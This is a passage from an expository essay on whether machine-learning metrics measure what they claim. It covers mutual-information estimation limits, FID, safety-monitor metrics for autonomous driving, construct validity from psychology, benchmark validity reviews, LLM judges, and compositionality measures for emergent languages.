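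If the loss from a cut is the mutual information between its two sides, an algorithm by Maurice Queyranne finds the exact minimum in roughly n³ steps for n neurons, or about 28 million for the worm. This speed depends on that choice of loss, so someone who adopts it for convenience may have changed the formulation. Each step also requires the entropy of a large group of neurons, and 302 neurons that are each on or off have 2³⁰² joint states. Researchers commonly assume that the activity follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), which makes the entropies easy to calculate but adds another possible source of error.

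### When nobody knows the right answers

A self-driving car may have a safety monitor, a component that checks the vision system for mistakes and can stop the car. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three ideal metrics for such monitors. Safety gain is how much safer the monitor makes the system, averaged over every situation the system could meet. Residual hazard is the danger that remains, compared with a vision system that makes no mistakes. Availability cost is how much the monitor interferes with the system's job.

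Nobody can calculate these measures exactly in practice, because that would require a model of everything that follows from each decision, in every kind of traffic and weather, and the correct interpretation of every possible camera image. Guerin and colleagues therefore relaxed the definitions by averaging over a set of labeled examples instead of all situations, and by replacing the real consequences of a decision with an approximation.

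One common approximation treats all undetected vision errors as equally dangerous and all false alarms as equally harmful. It therefore penalizes a system no more for mistaking a "stop" sign for "speed limit 30" than for mistaking "speed limit 30" for "speed limit 20".

A driving simulator made it possible to compare this approximation with what happened to the car. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in 53 simulations, many with image faults such as smoke or sun glare.

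| Method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting vision errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Simulated outcomes | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

According to the first method, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. In the simulations, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%.

Availability fell so much partly because any emergency stop ended the run. If 6.5% of frames set off a false alarm, and the alarms were independent, the first would come on average about 15 frames into a run of 220. A real car could start moving again, so the simulation may exaggerate the loss of availability. The simulation is also an approximation, but unlike a count of errors per frame, it accounts for how errors add up over a journey.

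Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap for drones choosing emergency landing sites. A monitor handled about 80% of the hazard when judged by how many unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would have landed, because rejecting a good site can leave the drone with worse options.

### Too little data

Mutual information is defined by probabilities, but researchers usually have only counts. The naive estimator uses observed frequencies in place of probabilities, and it tends to give a positive value even when the true value is zero. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin twice, and we want to know how much the first person's flips reveal about the second's. The true answer is zero, but a quarter of the time both people get one head and one tail. The flips then appear perfectly linked, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0, so the average estimate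 is 0.25 bits.

For larger samples, a short calculation gives the approximate bias. Suppose an outcome has probability p, and its observed frequency after N observations is p + e. The error e is zero on average, and its square is p(1 − p)/N on average. For small errors,

−(p + e) ln(p + e) ≈ −p ln p − (1 + ln p)e − e²/(2p)

The middle term averages out to zero, and the last one averages −(1 − p)/2N. Adding this up over k possible outcomes gives −(k − 1)/2N. The naive estimate of entropy is therefore too low by about (k − 1)/2N nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

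The mutual information between actions and messages is H(actions) + H(messages) − H(both together). With a actions and m messages, there are am combinations, so the bias is

[−(a − 1) − (m − 1) + (am − 1)] / 2N = (a − 1)(m − 1) / 2N

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the same formula and applies it to a model of car insurance with three age groups and four levels of claim. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, but with 100 drivers the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as large. Subtracting the bias centers the estimate near the true value but doesn't reduce its random variation, which is roughly 0.02 nats at this sample size. A sample of 100 drivers is therefore still too small to measure the relationship.

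Published scores for random messages provide a check on the formula. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) measured the mutual information between agents' messages and their own actions in simple games, and did the same for random messages. The true value for random messages is zero, so any other estimate is bias. They used 1,000 test games for each trained pair.

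| Actions | Messages | Bias from the formula | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.0315 | 0.016 |

The first two rows agree to within the reported error of 0.001, but in the third, the reported score is only about half of what the formula gives. This may be because the agents rarely chose some of the eight actions. With four or five actions in regular use, the formula would give 0.0135 or 0.018, but this explanation is a guess. The agents' real messages scored between 0.19 and 0.54, so the bias was too small to explain those scores.

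The number of relevant outcomes is often unknown. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) points out that the correction requires this number, and that counting only the outcomes seen at least once underestimates it.

The correction also fails when data are sparse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applies it to neural networks. Where data were plentiful, the correction lowered the estimates by 0.114 bits on average, less than they varied between training runs. In the sparsest group, it lowered the average from 2.586 bits to −1.153, although mutual information cannot be negative. The negative value made this failure obvious, but some of the more sophisticated corrections failed without any visible sign. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) computes mutual information with two different estimators as a precaution.

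In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a further limit that no correction can remove. If a method gives a lower bound on mutual information that is very likely to hold whatever the distribution, that bound can grow only with the logarithm of the sample size.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. If someone draws 1,000 messages at random from a million equally likely ones, there is about a 61% chance that no message comes up twice. The sample then looks like one from an unlimited supply. But a million messages have an entropy of only 13.8 nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A method that reported much more than 13.8 nats for samples without repeats would be wrong too often when there were only a million messages. McAllester and Stratos's general ceiling for N samples is 2 ln N + 5 nats.

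The ceiling is lower for many methods in use, which treat mutual information as a divergence, a measure of how far the joint distribution of two variables is from the one they would have if they were independent. Suppose we altered the independent distribution so that each draw had a 1-in-N chance of coming from the joint distribution. The divergence would then be at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, a sample of N draws from the altered distribution would contain none from the joint distribution, and nobody could tell it from a sample of the original independent distribution. A method whose guarantee also covers the altered distribution can therefore rarely report more than ln N.

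Under this ceiling, certifying 20 nats takes at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same exponential requirement. A message of ten random digits carries 23 nats, so 20 is not extreme. The general ceiling of 2 ln N + 5 is looser. It rules out certifying 20 nats only with fewer than about 1,800 samples, but it doesn't imply that any method can succeed with that many.

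Researchers can avoid both limits by giving up the guarantee or by making assumptions about the distribution. For example, if they know there are only four actions and six messages, 1,000 games are plenty.

### Borrowed models

Sometimes the missing ingredient is a description of what matters. To judge an image generator, researchers want to know how much its pictures differ from real photographs, but comparing pixels is little use, because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels and hardly changes how it looks. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, borrows a network called Inception-v3 that Google had trained to classify photographs. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. If the real images' features have mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and the generated images' features have mean μ_g and covariance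 Σ_g, then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated images have 0.5 and 2, the FID is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

The FID formula gives an exact distance between two Gaussian distributions, but image features need not be Gaussian. Suppose there is a single feature, which is −1 in half of the real images and 1 in the other half, while in generated images it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The means and standard deviations match, so the FID is zero, even though most generated images have feature values that no real image has.

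FID also depends on the number of images. Even if two sets of N images come from the same source, their means and standard deviations will differ slightly by chance. With one Gaussian feature of standard deviation σ, this gives an average FID of about 3σ²/N instead of zero. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, which is why researchers usually generate 50,000 images. Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 that this bias depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for every generator doesn't fully remove the problem. They proposed computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample.

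Larger samples don't correct errors caused by the choice of network. FID compares images using features from Inception-v3, which was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so the features emphasize whatever distinguishes those categories. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in 2022 that selecting generated images so that their mix of predicted categories matches that of the real images can lower FID without making the images look any better.

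Several replacements change the features, the formula or both. Stein and colleagues found in 2023 that features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels, gave a better basis for comparison. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed another alternative, CMMD, in 2024. It takes features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and compares them using a distance that does not assume they are Gaussian.

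In 2025, research papers still commonly reported FID, which allowed comparison with older work, and some added a version that uses DINOv2 features. A newer network may have fewer blind spots than Inception-v3, but it will have some of its own. Developers of text-to-image systems also relied on human votes between pairs of images and on tests of whether an image matches its prompt.

Compression-based scores can also depend on models built for other purposes. Elmoznino and colleagues compared five human languages by machine-translating English image captions into the other four. They used a multilingual network's internal representations as the captions' meanings and assumed that the languages were equally expressive. The scores were about equal, with Japanese scoring slightly higher. This may reflect the languages themselves, but the machine-translated captions could also be more regular than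 ordinary writing, or the network could represent some languages better than others.

### Agreement with exact values

All of these estimators produce a number, even when it is far from the intended quantity. The most direct test is to run them on cases where the exact value can be calculated. McAllester and Stratos did this for mutual information using Gaussian variables, which have an exact formula. The table shows three of the methods they tested, with values in nats. CPC and MINE train neural networks to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information. The last column is McAllester and Stratos's own method, which trains models to predict one variable with and without knowledge of the other, then takes the difference between the two estimated entropies.

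| Exact value | CPC | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

CPC's estimate never exceeds 4.85, the natural logarithm of the 128 samples in each training step. Testing it only on the first case would have shown a moderate error and given no reason to expect an error of more than 100 nats on the third. Researchers therefore need to test an estimator across the range of values in which they will use it.

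The results somewhat overstate how well all of the methods work, because the experimenters tuned each one to get as close as possible to the known answer, which nobody can do with real data. The Gaussian model used for the last column also had the correct form for these variables, though a model with the wrong form did almost as well (104.16).

The exact mutual information between real texts is unknown, but shuffling which texts are paired creates a case where it should be zero. McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits between related news articles and −2.4 bits after shuffling. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the method can be wrong by at least 2.4 bits, but that is small compared with 120.

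Similar checks exist for other remedies. A researcher can compare a fast search for Φ with an exhaustive one on a ten-element system, or compute FID on artificial features whose means and covariances are known. Boldt and Mortensen could check the Danish-only version of XferBench because they had also run the full version. Agreement on small cases is weaker evidence about large cases than about small ones, since a search that finds the best of the 511 cuts of a ten-element system may still miss the best cut in a larger system with 10⁹⁰ of them.

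Kolmogorov complexity is the hardest to check because exact values are almost never available. The nearest substitute is to generate data from a short program and see whether the compressor finds a description about as short. In 2024, Elmoznino and colleagues built artificial representations from known rules, which would have suited this check. They calculated the complexities directly from the rules and did not run the neural-network estimator on the same data, so they tested the definition but not the estimator. Their score behaved as expected, for example falling when meanings depended on groups of words, as in idioms.

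## Kinds of evidence that a metric measures its property

An estimator can match its formulation exactly and still measure the wrong thing, as Shannon's count of correct digits did, so validation must also test whether the metric measures the intended property. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can look up a person's true anxiety or intelligence to check a test result. Much of the vocabulary for the evidence they use instead comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959).

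### Reliability

Reliability is the stability of a score across repetitions that should not change it. For example, if the topographic similarity of one pair of agents is 0.7 on one random sample of objects and 0.2 on another, the metric is unreliable at that sample size.

The property determines which repetitions should leave a score unchanged. Retraining the agents from a new random start produces a different language, so a different score may be correct. The topographic similarity of Talebirad and colleagues' most accurate agents varied a lot over three runs, but each run produced a different code, so the variation is weak evidence about the metric. Cronbach and Meehl likewise point out that a stable score can count for or against a test. For example, a test of passing moods would be suspect if it gave the same result every week.

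Low reliability weakens most other evidence. If two measures have independent errors, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28, the ceiling is √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48, even if both measure the same property. High reliability does little to show that a metric measures its property. For example, a model's file size is the same every time you check it, but it doesn't measure reasoning.

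### Content validity

A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of everything the property covers. A metric has less content validity if its items leave out an important part of the property or include a lot that doesn't belong to it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them can't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions would make the score more reliable but wouldn't fix this. Many compositionality metrics have a similar gap, since they miss cases like "good cook" and "good climber".

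### Convergent and discriminant validity

A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same property that use different methods. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other properties. Campbell and Fiske wanted evidence of both, because every test combines a property with a method, and two tests can agree just because they share a method.

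One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's character traits both by asking their classmates and by giving the children a word-association test. The table shows the correlations for two of the traits, with each measure's reliability on the diagonal.

| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | 0.82 | | | |
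| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | 0.80 | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.28 | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The word test for courtesy and classmates' ratings of courtesy correlate at only 0.13, well below the maximum of 0.48 that their reliabilities allow. The word test correlates slightly better with classmates' ratings of honesty. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, nearly as high as either rating's reliability. Perhaps the children rated classmates they liked highly on every trait. A researcher who had only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

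A test can also lose credibility if it correlates too highly with a test of something else. In the 1930s, the psychologist R. L. Thorndike studied a test of "social intelligence". Its section on recognizing other people's mental states correlated at 0.47 with a vocabulary test, but only at 0.23 with its section on remembering faces and 0.31 with its section on sense of humor. The data did not support treating social intelligence as separate from general mental ability.

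Chaabouni and colleagues' three measures of compositionality in emergent languages converged only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.38 with one another. Even the highest correlation, between topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, may overstate the agreement. Both scores fell as the number of available messages grew, so if that number varied between runs, the scores would tend to correlate for a reason unrelated to compositionality.

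When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether neither works, only one works, or the property is actually several properties. For compositionality, the last explanation seems most likely. The same code can score high on positional disentanglement and low on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or the reverse, and each score is correct under its metric's definition. Giving these properties separate names would be more useful than searching for one correct metric.

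Andreas compared tree reconstruction error (TRE) with human ratings of how compositional two-word phrases are. The ratings came from an existing dataset and ran from 0 to 5, with low ratings for phrases like "gravy train" and high ratings for ones like "graduate student". He trained a network on 250 million words of news text to represent words and phrases as vectors, then used TRE to measure how far each phrase's vector was from the best possible sum of vectors for its two words.

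The rank correlation between TRE and the ratings was −0.34. The correlation is negative, as it should be, because a lower TRE means a more compositional phrase. The extremes also look sensible: "polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest. But TRE accounts for only about 12% (0.34²) of the variation in the ranks of the ratings.

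Noise in the ratings and the way the network represents phrases could each account for some of the rest. The result also applies only to the version of TRE that combines words by addition. For emergent languages, Andreas used a different distance and a partly learned rule for combining pieces, so the evidence from English phrases may not apply to them.

Another of Andreas's experiments gives reason to question TRE's discriminant validity. Over ten training runs of an image classifier, TRE had a correlation of 0.70 with the mutual information between the images and the network's representations. Andreas considers this consistent with the idea that networks find compositional representations as they discard irrelevant information. But a representation that carries almost no information is also easy to rebuild from pieces, as with language C, so TRE may partly measure how little a representation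 encodes. Both explanations predict that TRE and mutual information fall together, as they did in the second half of training, when their correlation was 0.71.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed using correlations like these to set bounds on validity. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, the relevant share is between about 36% (0.60 squared) and 84%. They called the lower bound tentative because the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity.

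By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.70 would make at least 49% of the variation in TRE irrelevant if compositionality were defined as independent of information. Few people would define it so strictly, since a network could really become more compositional as it discards information. The bound holds only if the theory behind it is right, which may be one reason it is rarely used. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* says that few psychologists quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

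### Predictive validity, and whether compositional languages generalize

A metric has predictive validity if it forecasts an outcome that matters. Cronbach and Meehl's example is an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something about their work. Scores that are unrelated to the outcome, or related in the wrong direction, count against the metric. Boldt and Mortensen checked XferBench's predictive validity against performance in machine translation.

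Researchers often expect compositional languages to generalize better, so one can test whether a compositionality metric predicts generalization. In Andreas's experiment with 100 pairs of agents, the speaker saw two objects with two attributes each, and the listener had to reconstruct both from the message. A third of the combinations never appeared in training. Lower TRE went with a smaller gap between reward on familiar and new combinations (a correlation of 0.50), but also with lower reward (0.57).

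The gap is a poor measure of generalization on its own. If a speaker sends the same message every time, the listener does about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, so the gap is close to zero. Andreas therefore repeated the analysis using only the pairs that earned more than 0.5 on new combinations. TRE's correlation with the gap was then 0.6, and its correlation with reward fell to 0.38 but didn't change sign. So lower TRE still tended to go with lower reward, even among agents that communicated fairly well. TRE passed this test if generalization means a small gap, but not if it means high reward.

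In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues also found no correlation between their compositionality measures and generalization to new combinations. The same year, Kharitonov and Baroni found that, depending on the task, non-compositional languages could generalize as well as compositional ones, or better.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a prediction may fail because the metric doesn't measure the property, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a bad test. Here the theory is the most likely problem. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that new agents learned the more compositional languages more easily, which would be surprising if the scores were meaningless. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to keep a metric and change the theory, but only if they then test the revised theory on new data. Otherwise almost any result could be taken as support for the metric.

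### Is validity about causes or about conclusions?

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not a test. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later developed this idea into the standard view in educational and psychological testing. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation and use of scores, and it comes in degrees (Hathcoat, 2013, *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*).

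The best argument for this view is that the same scores can support one conclusion and not another. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Calling GSM8K valid or invalid would hide that difference. Kane also asks researchers to write down each step from the score to the conclusion before they collect evidence, so they know which steps need checking. If a hospital uses a medical benchmark to choose a model, one step is the assumption that the exam questions resemble the questions its patients ask.

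*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) presents the main alternative, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The paper calls for research on how the attribute produces the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

Borsboom and colleagues base their case on the limits of correlation. The number of parameters in a language model predicts its scores on many reasoning tests, but it isn't a measure of reasoning, because being better at reasoning doesn't cause a model to have more parameters. Correlations alone don't show which way the causation runs. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a test can also be valid before anyone has evidence for it, just as a thermometer can work before anyone has checked it.

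A defender of the standard view could reply that there is no support for interpreting parameter counts as reasoning ability, so that metric fails under both views. The causal definition also leaves open how much each property affects a score. GSM8K scores depend on both reading comprehension and arithmetic, so GSM8K could be a valid test of either, but its users would still need to know how much of the variation comes from each.

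For capabilities, the causal definition points to a kind of evidence that AI researchers can get more easily than psychologists can, because they can alter part of a network and rerun the same test. The definition fits compositionality less well. A language's positional disentanglement is calculated directly from its messages, so there is no hidden process to discover. The open question is whether the formula matches what people mean by "compositional", which is a matter of interpretation.

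### How benchmark designers justify their scores

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often the designers of language model benchmarks provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that didn't meet the criteria, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

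| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for the benchmark's validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions that papers gave to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Reuse makes it more likely that a model has already seen the questions in training, and a high score may then reflect memory. For example, models did considerably worse on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had entered their training data.

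The review's own coding has a reliability problem. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Percentages that depend on judgment, such as the share of contested definitions, could therefore change noticeably with different reviewers. Still, coding errors alone are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical tests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

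The 53.4% figure covers any kind of evidence, including an argument that the tasks are realistic. Only about a third of the papers made the comparison that convergent validity requires, and comparing two benchmarks doesn't guarantee that they agree.

Bean and colleagues recommend studying the mistakes that models make, as Cronbach and Meehl did for students. If many students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't show that they are bad at mathematics. Similarly, if a model loses points for formatting its answers incorrectly, the benchmark is partly a test of formatting.

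### Estimating capabilities from many benchmarks

One of Bean's coauthors has tried to quantify validity from the scores themselves. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts with a standard tool from psychology, the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one system's scores on several tests, f is its level on a smaller number of unobserved capabilities, and e is the error specific to each test. The table L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test is connected to each capability. Suppose two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one capability, and a history test has a loading of 0.1. If the scores are standardized and nothing else connects the tests, the mathematics tests will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the history test will correlate with them at only 0.08 and 0.07. High loadings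 for tests of the same capability are evidence of convergent validity, and low loadings for other tests are evidence of discriminant validity.

Language models have a complication that people don't. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor that looks like general intelligence may only reflect size. Kearns therefore made capabilities depend on n, the number of parameters:

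f = w log n + u

y = Lf + e

where w gives the effect of size on each capability, and u is the part that size doesn't explain. The scores y are transformed to allow for guessing and for the fact that no score can exceed 100%. If b is the raw score and c is the score expected from guessing,

y = β + (1/α) log[(b − c)/(1 − b)]

where α and β adjust for how sharply the test separates models and how hard it is. On a test with two options per question, c is 0.5. With α = 1 and β = 0, raw scores of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 become 0, 1.39 and 2.20. The last five percentage points therefore count for more than half as much as the 15 before them.

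Kearns fitted several versions to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The scores came from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025. The table shows how much of the tests' shared variation the two largest factors explained.

| Transformed scores? | Size included? | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72% | 16% |
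| Yes | No | 41% | 37% |
| Yes | Yes | 41% | 36% |

The dominant factor disappears in the second row, where the model includes only the transformation, without size, so much of the apparent general ability may have come from fitting straight lines to scores that level off near 100%. Kearns instead concludes that including size reveals the dominant factor to be an illusion. Adding size did improve two statistics that weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters, though it made several measures of fit slightly worse.

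Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predict performance on a new set of puzzles. Each of the 19 sets served in turn as the new one, and the method predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that does not account for errors specific to each test, and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one set of puzzles. The advantage over size alone was much larger, which suggests the factors contain information that size does not.

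All 19 sets use multiple-choice questions from one benchmark. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is one method, so a factor could reflect skill at multiple-choice puzzles as much as reasoning. The models also aren't fully independent. In an earlier analysis of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns removed only the 181 with missing results. An obvious next step would be to add open-ended questions and check whether the same factors appear.

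### Language models as judges

Some abilities, such as writing a good summary, are hard to score automatically. Researchers increasingly use language models to grade the answers, and 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did so at least in part. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this practice has spread faster than the evidence for it.

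Early studies justified using a model as a judge with convergent validity, by showing that the model's grades correlated with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings are often poor evidence. They looked at how three studies used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, and were supposed to rate fluency by whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. One of the three studies gave its judge a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave no definition.

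If a judge's grades don't match the human ratings, the judge may have graded something different from what the people rated. Noise in the human ratings also limits the correlation. If their reliability is 0.5, even a perfect judge can be expected to reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. A high correlation is ambiguous too, because people and models may both prefer something unrelated to fluency, such as longer summaries.

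Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that language models mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. A table like Campbell and Fiske's would test this better than a single correlation. People and the model would each rate the same summaries for fluency and relevance. If the model's fluency grades agreed more closely with its own relevance grades than with people's fluency ratings, it would probably be grading a general impression. Newer models may follow definitions more closely than the ones in these studies, but that wouldn't make the old human ratings more reliable.

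### Checking a metric without a better one

Validation can look circular. To check a judge against human ratings, we must already trust the ratings, and checking those would require another measure. Hathcoat gives the example of someone who sorts good apples from bad by color. They can't tell whether the sorting worked unless they have another way to recognize a good apple.

Cronbach and Meehl use the history of the thermometer to show how people can come to trust a measure over the judgments that first justified it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they had some reason to trust a column of mercury because it roughly agreed with those judgments. But different observers could also read the same value from the thermometer, and it made other regularities clearer, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Later, the kinetic theory of heat gave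 people another reason to trust it by explaining why mercury expands.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault had to choose between kinds of thermometer that disagreed at high temperatures, with no better instrument to check them against. He tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass matched at the freezing and boiling points of water but diverged at higher temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much more closely, so he preferred them. The test doesn't require knowing the true temperature, but it can only rule instruments out, since two thermometers that are both stuck at 20 degrees also agree.

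Some compositionality metrics fail Regnault's test. Topographic similarity can change greatly with the choice of distance between objects, and the two formulas called positional disentanglement can disagree almost completely. Researchers could find these disagreements without knowing how compositional any language is, and could fix them by agreeing on one version of each metric.

The parallel with thermometers is weaker in other respects. Thermometers agreed well enough over ordinary temperatures for people to believe they measured one thing, whereas some compositionality metrics barely correlate. We also have no theory that explains why a compositional language should get a particular score, as kinetic theory does for temperature readings. The closest equivalent to a melting point may be how easily new agents learn a language, because compositionality scores have predicted it. Predicting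 it better across many kinds of agents would be a reason to prefer a revised metric.

Cronbach and Meehl's other example shows the risk of trusting a metric over expert judgment too early. Psychologists first trusted Binet's intelligence test because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would accept a child's IQ score of 135 even if three teachers complained that the child was stupid. That is reasonable only if other evidence had come to support the test in the meantime, as it had for the thermometer. A benchmark's past agreement with experts isn't enough reason to trust it over them when they disagree about a new kind of model.

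People who study trained systems can write a language with a known structure and test whether a metric detects it. They know the right answer because they built the language, so they don't have to rely on another metric for it, an advantage that physicists and psychologists did not have.

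## Testing metrics on cases with known answers

A positive control is a test case that clearly has the property a metric is meant to measure, and a negative control is one that clearly lacks it. Borderline cases have the property in an unusual form or only under some definitions.

Shannon's count of correct digits shows why a test needs more than positive controls. The count is right for a channel without errors. Its faults are clearest for pure noise, which is a negative control, and for a channel that flips every digit, which is a borderline case.

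### Nine hand-built codes

In 2020, Korbak and colleagues tested seven measures of compositionality on nine codes they had written, most of them for objects with 25 colors and 25 shapes. The positive control worked like language A, with one letter for each color and one for each shape. In one negative control, the "holistic" code, every object had its own randomly chosen pair of letters. In the other, the "random" code, they drew each letter separately, so two objects could share a message. In a small example they published, a gold square and a red rectangle both have the message "fb".

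They called the other six codes non-trivially compositional. Composition is trivial if a phrase refers to the things that all its parts describe. For example, "blue circle" refers to things that are both blue and circles. "Biggest apple" doesn't work this way, because there is no set of biggest things that could overlap with the set of apples.

| Code | How it works |
|---|---|
| Order-sensitive | A letter names a color in first place and a shape in second, so d can mean "blue" or "square" |
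| Negation | A box is x, and a circle is !x, or "not a box" |
| Context-sensitive | A blue square is e, c or ec, depending on whether the receiver needs the color, the shape or both |
| Entangled | The first letter gives the color's number minus the shape's, and the second gives their sum, both as remainders |
| Rotated | The same difference and sum, without remainders |
| Diagonal | The first letter gives the sum, and the second picks out one object with that sum |

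Five of the measures were topographic similarity, the two kinds of disentanglement, context independence and tree reconstruction error (TRE). The sixth was conflict count, the number of times a letter departs from its usual meaning. The seventh was generalization, which Korbak and colleagues measured by training a new receiver on the messages for 80% of the objects and testing it on the rest.

Almost all the measures gave high scores to the positive control and low scores to the negative ones, so a test with only clear-cut cases would have revealed few problems. But most measures scored the richer codes as non-compositional, or at best detected only the simplest ones, such as negation and order-sensitivity. Only TRE gave all six high scores. The main experiment used a version of TRE that learns a linear rule for combining the pieces, though plain addition did about as well.

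Generalization was low for five of the six codes, including negation. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the receiver may have lacked the capacity to learn them. If so, this measure depends on the receiver as well as the language.

The entangled code shows why the other measures fail. Suppose the color is number 3 and the shape is number 1. The letters then stand for their difference, 2, and their sum, 4. A receiver can recover the color by adding the two letters and halving the result, and the shape by subtracting and halving. But each letter carries exactly as much information about color as about shape, so positional disentanglement is 0. Changing only the color changes both letters, while changing color and shape together sometimes changes just one. With 25 colors and 25 shapes, and sums and differences that don't wrap around, this gives a topographic similarity of about −0.07, slightly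 worse than the average for a random code.

TRE succeeds partly because of how Korbak and colleagues measured error. Their version gives each candidate letter a number, turns the numbers into probabilities, and has a low error if the correct letter is probable. For color c and shape h, the number −(s − c + h)² is highest when the candidate letter s is the correct first letter. Expanded, it is −s² + 2sc − 2sh, plus a term that is the same for every s and so doesn't affect the probabilities. Addition can represent the remaining terms because they are the sum of a part that depends on the color and a part that depends on the shape.

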